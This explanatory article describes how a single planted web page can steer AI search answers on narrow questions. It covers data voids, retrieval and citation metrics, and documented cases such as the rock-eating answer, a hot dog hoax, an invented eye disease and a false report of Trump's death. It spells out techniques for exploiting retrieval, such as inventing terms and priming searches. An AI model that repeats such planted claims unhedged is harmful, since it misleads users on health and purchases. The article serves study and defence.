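# How a single planted web page can steer AI search answers to narrow questions

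## How an AI search answer is made and where a planted page enters

AI search uses a language model to answer a question from web pages looked up when the question is asked. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode all work this way, at least some of the time. AI search returns a few paragraphs of prose, usually with links, instead of a traditional search engine's list of pages for the user to open and compare. The underlying method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A search system fetches documents, software adds their text to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from both. This lets the model answer questions about events after its training, or topics its training barely covered.

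The method also gives the people who write web pages some influence over the answer. For most questions, many writers share that influence. But for a narrow question, meaning one that few existing web pages address, a single page can make up most of what the model reads. A planted page is a page or post that somebody publishes to get AI search to repeat a claim, and it is most likely to work when genuine pages are scarce. In 2026, several research groups measured how often planted pages work and how quickly they stop working once genuine pages compete.

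### One question, step by step

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. Ulvexa is a hoax. Its promoter picked a name that the web had no information about, a gap researchers call a data void, and then filled it. If the promoter published just one page, its content would have to pass through several steps before reaching the parent.

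The model first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and particular products, people or organizations whose details may have changed, and answers directly when established facts are enough. A planted page can't affect an answer from memory. Ulvexa is not in the model's memory, so the model will probably search. Assistants also search for most other prompts. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) analysed about 600 prompts on each of ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, and the platforms searched for nearly all of them.

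Next the model turns the question into search queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to a search provider, read the results and then send a more specific query. Google calls its version query fan-out. It turns a question about a lawn full of weeds into several simultaneous searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

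AI search tools rewrite users' questions more heavily than these examples suggest. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded what ChatGPT's website did to produce 1,600 answers with its GPT-5.5 Instant setting. It sent an average of 1.45 queries per answer, and none matched the user's question word for word. A GPT-5.4 setting with extended reasoning sent almost twelve, over about three rounds. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet service to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface. The model kept 43% of the question's words, and when they repeated a question on the same day, the two sets of queries overlapped by under 3%. So a publisher has to match queries that the software words differently each time. An invented name such as Ulvexa makes this much easier, because it is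 hard to write a query about it without using the name.

The queries go to an index, a stored record of pages that automated programs called crawlers have visited. A page outside the index cannot affect the answer. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any given page. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet of text. OpenAI asks site owners to admit its crawler and also does not promise placement. Guerra and colleagues found that such conditions do stop some pages when they published 56 pages on fabricated topics. Google indexed the pages on an established site, and those the researchers submitted by hand from new sites, within two days. Crawlers associated with AI companies took ten days to reach the established site. The 15 pages that the researchers put on new sites and left for crawlers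 to find never appeared in an answer.

A page's rank in the search results then affects whether the answer cites it. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT's search returned 26 pages per question on average, and the answer cited three. The model cited 44% of the pages at the top of the list and 3.5% of those between eleventh and twentieth place. Of the pages on the list, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, so ranking well on Google doesn't guarantee ranking well in ChatGPT's search. Some of the advantage of first place comes from reading order. When Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if the source came first and 43% if it came last. Order had no such effect on Gemini's model.

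*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports a laboratory test with a similar result. The researchers added a fake product to one page in a saved set of ten search results. When that page ranked first, the two most susceptible models recommended the fake product in 27% of tests. When it ranked anywhere lower, the rate for the six models tested was between 1% and 4%. A high rank is therefore the hardest thing for a planted page to get on a subject with many competing pages. On Ulvexa, a planted page may rank high with little effort because almost nothing else matches.

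Text from the search results now enters the model's context window, the material it can take into account as it writes. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every result goes in. In newer versions, Claude first writes a small program to keep only what is relevant. This filtering doesn't test whether a page is true, and a page written about Ulvexa is highly relevant to the parent's question.

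How the model uses the text depends on the other pages and on its prior knowledge, meaning what it can say about a subject from training alone. Chen and Koudas found evidence of both influences. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named an internet provider that the user had not mentioned, no page cited in the answer named that provider, which suggests the name came from prior knowledge. They then ran the same analysis on software for architecture and engineering firms, a market of small vendors that the model hardly knew. The odds that an answer named a vendor were roughly forty times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about four times as high for internet providers. These are correlations about brand names, and they don't show that a model will repeat a falsehood. But they fit the expectation that a page has more influence when the model has little other information.

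Even then, the model can add a warning that weakens the effect, for instance that it found a single unofficial source. In Guerra and colleagues' main test, 149 answers drew on the fabricated pages, and 73% of these contained no warning or hedge about the material.

### Retrieved, cited, repeated

A page can get through some of these steps and fail at others, and published success rates differ partly because researchers measure success at different steps. A page is retrieved if the search returns it, cited if the answer links to it, and repeated if its claim appears in the answer's text, with or without a link.

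Repetition is the hardest to detect, because models paraphrase and a true or common statement could have come from another source. To trace it, researchers use markers, which are invented names, phrases or numbers that exist only on the planted page. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measure links and markers separately. Their citation rate is the share of answers that link to a planted page, and their marker rate is the share whose text contains a marker. Luo and Chen use a third measure, the fooled rate, which is the share of tests in which the model names the fake product in its recommendation.

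None of these figures can stand in for another. Zhang and colleagues scored how strongly each cited page had shaped the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 built from things like overlapping phrases and how many paragraphs referred to the page. Perplexity linked to 16 sources per prompt with an average score of 0.06, and ChatGPT to 7 with an average of 0.27. A link on ChatGPT thus tended to mean a good deal more than a link on Perplexity. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* makes a similar distinction for Chinese platforms, sorting citations into *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026)

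's three grades: nominal, general and deep.

A link may not show where the text came from. Google says in *AI features and your website* that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, so some links may point to pages that didn't influence the wording. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that 7% of the citations from GPT-4o models were absent from their search logs, though the logs may have been incomplete. Chen and Koudas tested a newer model and found all 22,315 cited addresses among the pages its searches had returned. A real link to a relevant page can also accompany a claim that the page doesn't support. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of research reports by 14 models, all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant content, but only 48% passed the factual check.

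Studies also define "cited" differently. Guerra and colleagues use "cited" for answers that contain both the planted content and a link, "listed" for a link without the content, and "used" for the content without a link. Jiang and colleagues count a page as cited if ChatGPT attached it to a source that it selected, even if the user never saw a separate link. For the parent asking about Ulvexa, the important questions are whether the false claim appears and whether the answer endorses it. The marker rate comes closer to measuring this than the citation rate does, but it also counts answers that quote a marker in order to doubt it.

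### What "poisoning" means here

A planted page changes what the model reads when it answers a question. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the phrase "poisoning the AI", which people often use for this, wrongly suggests lasting damage to the model. With search turned off, the same model has nothing to repeat about Ulvexa. If the page drops out of the index, later searches cannot retrieve it. The page can also affect answers as soon as a search finds it, without a company having to train a new model.

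Training-data poisoning changes a model's weights, and the attacker must get doctored examples into the data the model learns from. Writing directly into a private document collection, such as the files a company's internal assistant searches, changes what the model reads, as a planted page does, but the attacker doesn't have to get into a public index and outrank other websites. Prompt injection can arrive through an ordinary web page, but it uses instructions, often hidden from human readers, to try to make the model abandon its task. A planted page of the kind discussed here contains false evidence and no instructions, so a model that repeats the evidence is still doing the task the user gave it. Luo and Chen argue that this makes web pollution hard to spot, because the page reads like an ordinary review, the answer is still a recommendation, and there are no strange commands for a filter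 to catch.

### What the publisher can and cannot do

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary publisher can open accounts on public platforms, post through the normal forms and put questions to AI search like any other user. They have no access to the index, the ranking system, the model's weights or its training data. Guerra and colleagues grant much the same powers to their attacker, who chooses the subject, the site and what the page contains.

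The choice of site matters because a search engine may rank a new page partly on the reputation of the whole site. On user-generated sites, such as forums and blog platforms, account holders can post without editorial approval and may still benefit from that reputation. Luo and Chen classified the results of 225 product searches, mostly for Chinese shopping and services, and found a user-generated page in first place in at least 52% of them. There is an industry around writing and placing web content so that AI search cites or repeats it, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). Much of it is ordinary marketing by real businesses.

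A publisher cannot control the user's wording but can influence it. The promoter of Ulvexa might visit a parents' forum, say that nothing else helped, and urge people to look up the name. Guerra and colleagues call this priming, and their experiments assume that the user has already heard the term and types it in. Their success rates therefore apply to questions that mention Ulvexa by name. The experiments do not cover much broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, for which there are many competing pages.

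The publisher also can't count on getting the same result twice. Jiang and colleagues put each question to ChatGPT twenty times, and in the GPT-5.5 setting, 45% of the pages that came up for a typical question appeared in only one run. Fewer than 8% appeared in fourteen or more. A screenshot of one steered answer therefore proves that steering is possible but is very weak evidence of how many users would see it. The study used ordinary questions that many pages match, and results might well vary less between runs when only a handful of pages match.

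### What a written answer hides

A traditional results page for Ulvexa would probably look wrong. It might list one unfamiliar site that uses the name, followed by some blogs and forum threads about other things, but no hospital, regulator or newspaper. Guerra and colleagues point out that users can see this odd mix in a list of links but not in a written answer. The model writes equally fluent paragraphs whether it had one usable page or twenty.

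The number of links in an answer does not make up for the missing list. In Chen and Koudas's 90-day collection, ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average and none in nearly a third of its answers, so an answer that relies on a single page does not stand out. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This is a good way to catch a model that has misread its source, but a planted page will pass the check because its author wrote it to support that claim. OpenAI also recommends consulting an authoritative source when accuracy matters, but none exists for Ulvexa.

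## Why few competing pages make an answer easy to steer

Names like Ulvexa caused trouble for search engines years before AI search existed. In 2016, Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd were watching people try to capture search terms that hardly anyone else used. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, boyd recalls that some were conspiracy theorists and some sold supplements. Golebiewski called the gaps they exploited data voids.

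The theory developed for ordinary search explains much of what happens in AI search, but it leaves out the language model's prior knowledge, which can lead the model to give less weight to a page that a search engine would simply list.

### Data voids in ordinary search

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) compares searches by how many pages they match. "Basketball" matches an almost endless supply, "underwater basket weaving" matches far fewer, and a random string of letters matches none, which does no harm. The risky searches match a few pages, most of them poor. A search engine can only rank pages that somebody has written. The engines of the time, which boyd says "were designed to try to return something, anything," never told users that there was too little information.

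One of Golebiewski and boyd's examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd judged that anyone could get a new page onto that first page with a little effort. On Bing, users looked at the second page of results for fewer than 3% of queries.

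The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* sorts data voids into five types, including breaking news and strategic new terms. In breaking news, people search for a place or a name before reporters have published much about it. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people who wanted to blame the left posted on Twitter and Reddit to link the town with Antifa, and within hours they had influenced the first page of results. Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators publish pages about and then push into public use. Conspiracy theorists did this with "crisis actor", originally a name for someone who plays a casualty in an emergency drill, by applying it to real victims of mass shootings.

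Outdated terms become data voids when people keep searching for a phrase that most writers have dropped. Guerra and colleagues give the example of "social justice", a phrase on which activists and institutions gave way to hostile writers who preferred "social justice warriors". Fragmented concepts are subjects with two wordings that lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in the summer of 2018. Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded searches, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", which led people to deniers' pages because authoritative sources seldom addressed the question in that form.

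The five types overlap. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist website. The first edition of *Data Voids* classifies that phrase under problematic searches, while *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) lists it as a strategic term. The types also don't cover every bad result for an obscure search. *Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit of Google searches for members of the US Congress, found misleading results that fitted none of the types and showed no sign of manipulation.

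Data voids seem to make up a small share of searches. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries from social media posts that urged people to look something up, and ran them through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. A classifier trained on Google's warnings about unreliable results marked between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality voids. The queries are not a representative sample of what people search for. Most were also in English, and the researchers think the share could be higher in other languages.

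### Four meanings of "narrow"

Calling a question narrow can mean that few people ask it, that few pages answer it, that a language model knows little about the subject, or that the wording is unusual. Ulvexa is narrow in all four ways, so it illustrates the danger well but does not show which of the four is responsible. The table compares it with three real searches. Two of them predate AI search, so their entries in the column on prior knowledge are based on a hypothetical model that finished training beforehand.

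| Search | People asking | Pages that answer it | Model's prior knowledge | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Ulvexa safe for my child? | Only those who have heard the name | One, by its promoter | None | Invented name |
| Sutherland Springs, in the first hours | A great many | Few | None about the attack | Ordinary place name |
| "Nigritude ultramarine", 2004 | Mostly contestants | A great many | None | Invented phrase |
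| How many rocks should I eat?, early 2024 | Almost nobody | Almost no serious ones | Plenty | Plain words |

Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs before the attack. Afterward, a great many people did, when few reliable pages existed. First Draft's *Data deficits* treats the demand for information and its supply as two separate things to monitor. It describes how people began asking in January 2020 why bottles of Dettol disinfectant already had the word "coronavirus" on the back.

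Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a contest whose organizers invented the phrase "nigritude ultramarine," which appeared nowhere on the web, and offered prizes to whoever could get a page to the top of Google's results for it. Search-optimization specialists promptly published many pages containing the phrase. The blogger Anil Dash beat them with a single post that asked readers to link to it, and the post still ranked first fifteen years later. So an invented term has no competing pages only until other people find a reason to write about it, and a well-linked page can keep its lead long after they do.

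Unusual wording can also keep a search from finding the many pages that cover a subject. Some of the fabricated topics in Guerra and colleagues' experiment worked this way, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication. AI search might avoid this problem, because it rewrites the question and may search for the usual term instead. New wording is very common. Google has said that 15% of the queries it sees are new to it, a figure that its employee John Mueller revisited in a talk covered by Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Most of those queries are presumably new ways to ask about things that plenty of pages discuss.

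The number of pages that answer a question also doesn't show how much a model learned about the subject in training. Thousands of pages report last night's election result, but a model that finished training last year has no information about it. The same model's training data included a good deal about stones and human digestion, although almost nobody had written a serious page about how many rocks to eat.

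The number of competing pages and the wording help determine whether a search finds the planted page. Other pages and the language model's prior knowledge affect whether the model accepts the planted page's claims. The number of people who ask the question determines how many see the resulting answer.

### A formula and an invented example

The formula below is only an illustration of how these steps combine, and its numbers are made up. It assumes that an answer repeats a planted claim only if the search retrieves the page, the language model reads the page closely enough to draw on it, and the model then presents the claim as true.

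chance of repeating the claim = chance of retrieval × chance of reading, if retrieved × chance of belief, if read

Each chance is conditional on the step before, so it is correct to multiply them even though the steps influence one another.

Suppose that a search returns ten results, chosen at random from the pages that address the question, with irrelevant pages filling any leftover slots. Suppose also that the model draws on three of the relevant results, or on all of them if there are fewer. These rules determine the planted page's chances of being retrieved and read. Its chances of being believed are guesses, which assume that the competing pages contradict its claim and that the model has more prior knowledge of subjects with many pages.

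| Competing pages | Retrieved | Read | Believed | Answer repeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 30% | 5% | 0.003% |

With four competing pages, the planted page still gets a slot because there are only five pages for ten slots. The drop from 70% to 12% comes entirely from genuine pages that the model reads instead of the planted page or alongside it. Retrieval becomes uncertain only once there are ten competing pages. By 5,000, retrieval is the main obstacle, cutting the success rate by a factor of 500, while the other two steps together cut it by a factor of eight.

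In this example, the first few genuine pages protect the answer mainly by contradicting the planted page, while the thousands after them mainly crowd it out of the search results. Genuine pages that never mention the claim would give less protection at the belief step. A model given four good articles about other supplements could still add Ulvexa to its recommendations, because none of them gives a reason not to.

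The least realistic assumption is that slots go to pages at random. Search engines rank pages, and publishers try to write pages that rank well. If the planted page got a slot half the time despite 5,000 competitors, the success rate would be 0.75%, which is 250 times the rate with random selection. The example also assumes a single query, but Jiang and colleagues recorded about twelve with extended reasoning. Twelve independent queries would raise a 0.2% chance of retrieval to about 2.4%. Real queries about the same question overlap, so the gain would probably be smaller.

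The formula also helps explain why published success rates differ so much. Luo and Chen's test guaranteed retrieval, so their fooled rate depends only on the later steps, whereas Guerra and colleagues' rates include every page the search never found.

### From success rates to numbers of people

A success rate is the share of answers that repeat the false claim, but the harm depends on how many people receive those answers. Suppose that 200 parents ask about Ulvexa, and ten million people ask the question with 5,000 competing pages. At a success rate of 70%, 140 of the parents get an answer that repeats the false claim. At 0.003%, 300 of the ten million do. The planted page reaches more people on the common question, despite its much lower success rate, because that question has 50,000 times as many askers, and anything above about 23,000 times as many would have been enough. If the page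 ranked well enough to reach the 0.75% rate, 75,000 people would get the false claim.

These totals are averages and could arise in very different ways. If each user got a fresh draw of search results, about 300 of the ten million would see the claim. If everyone got the same ten results, 499 out of 500 such pages would reach nobody, and the other would reach 150,000 people. Jiang and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that reality is somewhere between these two cases. The closer it is to the second, the more a publisher gains by planting many pages in the hope that one appears in the results.

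Golebiewski and boyd gave most weight to how many people search for a term. In a passage that EC and colleagues quote, they write that data voids are generally "not a liability" until something makes more people search for the term. EC and colleagues are less sure. They distinguish a spike of interest, which draws a large audience and usually some reliable coverage, from a long tail of occasional searches, whose results may go uncorrected for years. Even twenty people a day add up to about 22,000 over three years.

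### How an invented term gets its askers

People don't ask about an invented term until somebody spreads it, so a page about Ulvexa could have a success rate of 100% and still mislead no one. Getting people to look up the term therefore matters as much as the page. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators mentioning a phrase on talk radio or working it into Wikipedia entries. Robertson and colleagues drew all of their 1.4 million queries from posts that tell people to search for something, which they call "search directives".

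Opponents of a claim can accidentally prime people to search for it. "Crisis actor" attracted few searches for most of the period after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. After the Parkland school shooting in February 2018, conspiracy theorists accused a survivor, David Hogg, of being a crisis actor, and CNN interviewed him on the evening of 20 February to let him respond. Searches for the term peaked the next morning. But news organizations were also publishing rebuttals by then, and EC and colleagues judge that anyone who searched for the phrase would almost certainly have found accurate pages.

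Priming therefore has a drawback for the publisher. It leads more people to ask about a term, but a term that spreads widely also attracts journalists and fact-checkers, whose articles become competing pages. Much depends on who publishes first. EC and colleagues compared searches with news coverage and found that *The Washington Post* and FactCheck.org corrected the rumour about Antifa and Sutherland Springs hours or even days after most people had stopped searching. The *San Antonio Express* and some blogs were faster.

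A promoter who spreads a term only in a private chat group or a small forum may avoid this attention. If so, the best term for a planted page may be one known to a few thousand people but no journalists. That would keep each case small and make it hard for researchers to find.

### The advice to eat rocks

In May 2024, just after Google released AI Overviews to all users in the United States, people discovered that it gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks they should eat. The Journal (2024) reported that the answer cited geologists at UC Berkeley and recommended "at least one small rock per day". The text came from an article in *The Onion*, a satirical publication. Few other pages addressed the question, so this single article shaped the answer without anyone intending it to. Many fake screenshots of AI Overviews were circulating that week, but Platformer's *Google's AI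 search setback* confirmed that the tool did recommend eating rocks.

Google used the term "data void" to explain what had happened in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Practically no one had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and few web pages addressed it seriously. A geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that copy, one of the only pages on the subject. In the formula, the chances of retrieval and reading were both high because there were almost no other pages for the search to return.

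It is harder to explain why the system accepted the claim. Language models are trained on more than enough text about rocks and digestion to recognize the advice as absurd, so this prior knowledge should have made the system very unlikely to accept it. But Google had built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support. This rule is meant to stop the language model from making things up, but here it may have led the model to favor a joke over its prior knowledge. The location of the copy may also have contributed, since an article about rocks looks more credible on a geology company's website than in *The Onion*. Strong prior knowledge protects users only if the system gives it some weight against the retrieved text.

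Google had an interest in presenting the mistake as a rare response to a strange question. Still, press reports are consistent with its account of where the text came from, and that account fits what Golebiewski and boyd had described six years earlier. One of Google's fixes was to detect nonsensical questions, for which it had no good answer, and show no AI Overview for them. The publicity also helped, because every news article about the mistake is now a competing page.

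### What should happen as the question gets broader

If the parent asks which supplements help children sleep, without mentioning Ulvexa, the promoter's page loses its exact match with the name and competes with thousands of others. The language model has also learned a lot about the subject in training. All three chances in the formula fall, but they should fall by different amounts. If slots went to pages at random, the chance of retrieval would barely change until there were enough genuine pages to fill the slots, and would then roughly halve each time their number doubled. To measure how much prior knowledge reduces the chance of belief, researchers have given models text that contradicts the models' training data.

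The number of pages discussing a claim can also grow while the question stays the same. If the new pages debunk the claim, a planted page should be less likely to get it repeated in the answer. If they endorse it, as many pages do with popular myths, the answer may well contain the claim, but the planted page contributes little to that result. Researchers can check whether the claim came from the planted page by including a marker that appears on no other page.

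Even on a broad, well-covered subject, one bad page can get into the answer if the search ranks it highly enough. In the same weeks as the rock answer, AI Overviews suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, a subject with many competing pages. Google traced the suggestion to a discussion forum. The formula doesn't account for ranking because it assumes the slots are filled at random.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of the general prediction in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Three concerned broad claims that mainstream media had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other ten were about details, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories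 in Armenia. None of the 96 answers to the broad questions linked to a Pravda site, but 34 of the 320 answers to the detailed questions did (about 11%).

The difference is in the predicted direction but is weak evidence for the theory. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. Five of the detailed questions also closely followed the wording of Pravda's own stories, so they matched those pages better than the broad questions did, in addition to having fewer genuine pages on their topics.

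Alyukov and colleagues take the pattern as evidence against the explanation that Russian operators had "groomed" the chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods. They reason that successful grooming would have produced links to Pravda on broad questions too. This reasoning is plausible if the falsehoods got into the models' training data, but much less convincing for pages that a chatbot finds through search, because those pages would also do best where they had the least competition. A flood of planted pages and a shortage of genuine ones could both contribute to the pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out a campaign aimed at data voids.

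## Public demonstrations and cases found in use

The advice to eat rocks was accidental, but in February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, set out to get the same kind of result on purpose. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimization, had told him that companies all over the web were steering AI answers with ordinary blog posts, and he wanted to see whether it was that easy. Other people have since caught publishers using planted pages to sell products, promote election candidates and steal money.

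### One page about hot dogs

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article presented competitive hot dog eating as a popular hobby among technology reporters. It ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Germain put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, followed by real journalists who had given permission and a few he had made up.

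The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain's account of what happened next. Less than 24 hours later, Germain asked several chatbots about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated his ranking, but Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have been more discerning or may just have been slower to pick up the page. If Claude had not yet retrieved the page, its answer does not show that it can resist a planted one.

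Some of the answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to him to take the article more seriously. If the effect is real, the models were treating a page's description of itself as evidence that the page was reliable. But this was one reporter's impression, and Jiang and colleagues found that answers can change considerably between repeated runs even when nobody has edited anything.

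The answers changed within a day, so they almost certainly came from search, although Schneier's title and Gizmodo's explanation both attribute the episode to bad training data.

Germain also wrote a page about the best hula-hooping traffic police officers, all of them invented. During Scientific American's podcast interview with him, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host Kendra Pierre-Louis typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google. The AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops, and an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. This shows that somebody other than Germain could get the false answer, although Pierre-Louis searched for almost exactly the subject of his page.

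Both questions were extremely narrow. Gizmodo looked up search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists and found no measurable interest. Because the contest never took place, no genuine page could contradict the ranking, and a model's training data could not include facts about it.

Germain's test did not include a broader question for comparison. He told Scientific American that he had not wanted to make the chatbots call him the best tech reporter, because that might be unethical, so he looked for something sillier. That was a reasonable choice for a journalist, but the "best tech reporter" question would have shown what happens when a planted page has thousands of competitors. His published accounts also omit the number of attempts and failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

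At least one attempt to repeat the trick failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first, but the answer still named Germain as champion. Germain's main explanation is that he had a head start. By then the web contained his own page, his BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false, and some blog posts by other people. Notopoulos was therefore planting a page on a question that other pages already covered. Her failure fits the theory, but it was a single attempt, and Germain thought there could be other reasons.

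The answers to the original question also changed. When Gizmodo tried a version of it, the AI Overview stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT produced a list of hypothetical champions, headed by the reporter Kara Swisher. When asked for real information, it called Germain's title fake and linked to his page and some of the follow-ups. However, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. The next day, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that called Germain the reigning champion and then explained that he had invented the contest.

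Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The better answers may have come from the news coverage rather than a fix, since anyone who searched for hot-dog-eating journalists in late February would have found several articles about a hoax.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team had already run a test with a more serious subject. They invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in 2025 ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania as a possible explanation to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed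 miserably* reports that several popular chatbots suggested it. Perplexity gave one user a figure for how common the disease was, according to Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

The bixonimania case is harder to fit into the theory than the hot dog case. A question containing the word "bixonimania" is as narrow as one about Ulvexa, but a question about sore eyes is broader, because many genuine pages discuss sore eyes and models learn about them in training. If a fake disease can turn up in answers about common symptoms, a few planted documents can sometimes affect the answer to a fairly broad question.

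That conclusion calls for caution because the press reports describe individual answers and don't show how often the fake disease came up in conversations about sore eyes. The preprints might also have entered the models' training data, which would make this partly a different problem from a search retrieving a planted page.

The documents' format probably helped. The Nurse.org article cites a study of 20 language models, which were more likely to accept and elaborate on false information when it was formatted like a clinical paper or a hospital discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. A preprint looks like medical evidence even if its contents are ridiculous, whereas Germain's page was a joke on a personal website, and some chatbots identified it as one.

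Some people also took the preprints as evidence. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) notes that they were full of warning signs that any reader should have spotted. But three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited them as legitimate sources in a paper for the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which retracted it after the hoax came out. The citation is the clearest documented damage from the experiment, and it could also have made the original problem worse. Until the retraction, a search for bixonimania could return a journal article by people with no connection to the hoax, which a model might well treat as independent support.

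### A hoax with many posts about a famous person

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, stated that Donald Trump and J.D. Vance had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traced the claim to r/poisonAI, a Reddit group with 45,000 subscribers that tries to get false information into AI systems. Its members had circulated joke posts about the deaths. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* reproduces one that dates Trump's death to 7 June and gives Vance's age as 205. In the post, Trump catches rabies from Vance after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. tells him that the vice president's bite will make him immortal.

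This case is consistent with the idea that planted pages work best when there is little competition, even though few living people have had more written about them than Trump. The search in the screenshot that spread online was "when did trump die of rabies", and genuine news organizations had no reason to publish anything about that. There was a similar gap in coverage for the question about eating rocks. The search about Trump also assumed he had died and asked only for the date.

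The model's prior knowledge was less useful here than it should have been in the rocks case, because training can teach a model that people don't live to 205 but not whether the president died last week.

The number of Reddit posts may also matter less than it seems. They presumably helped to spread the story, but the answer may still have depended on a single page. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page records that the answer cited an unrelated ABC News report and a false WKNA49 article written in the style of a news report. The WKNA49 site looked like a local West Virginia broadcaster's website.

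DuckDuckGo said someone had deliberately tricked Search Assist. AdNews calls the effect temporary. The only documented damage was a false answer that received news coverage.

### Product lists, forum posts and imitation newspapers

Germain's hot dog page parodied a practice in which a company publishes an article on the best products of some type, lists its competitors and puts itself at the top. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases when the user asked for the best of anything.

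Gizmodo repeats several of the examples he found. Searches for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies offering gold retirement accounts returned AI answers based on press releases from companies ranked highly in those answers. AI answers also falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects".

Thousands of pages discuss Turkish hair clinics, so the question about them isn't narrow in the sense used in earlier sections. But many of those pages come from people with something to sell, and independent comparisons are much scarcer. No single list determines the answer, though the answer may still be a summary of several advertisements. The question about the side effects of one brand of gummies is much closer to the Ulvexa case, because the manufacturer may be the only one who has written about it, and a single page could be enough to steer the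 answer. These examples show misleading answers on subjects where bad advice can be expensive or dangerous, but they don't identify anyone who lost money or became ill.

In March 2026, China Central Television exposed the use of AI answers to promote a fake fitness tracker. A made-up product has an advantage over a real clinic because it starts with no bad reviews and no real reviewers to write them.

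Sellers also post under other names. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes companies and marketing agencies flooding Reddit with promotional and fake posts. Much of this material went to r/biohackers, a forum for people who experiment with their own health. These campaigns use many posts and target questions that plenty of genuine pages already address, such as which supplement to take. The entry describes a risk to people who rely on AI for health information, but no particular injury.

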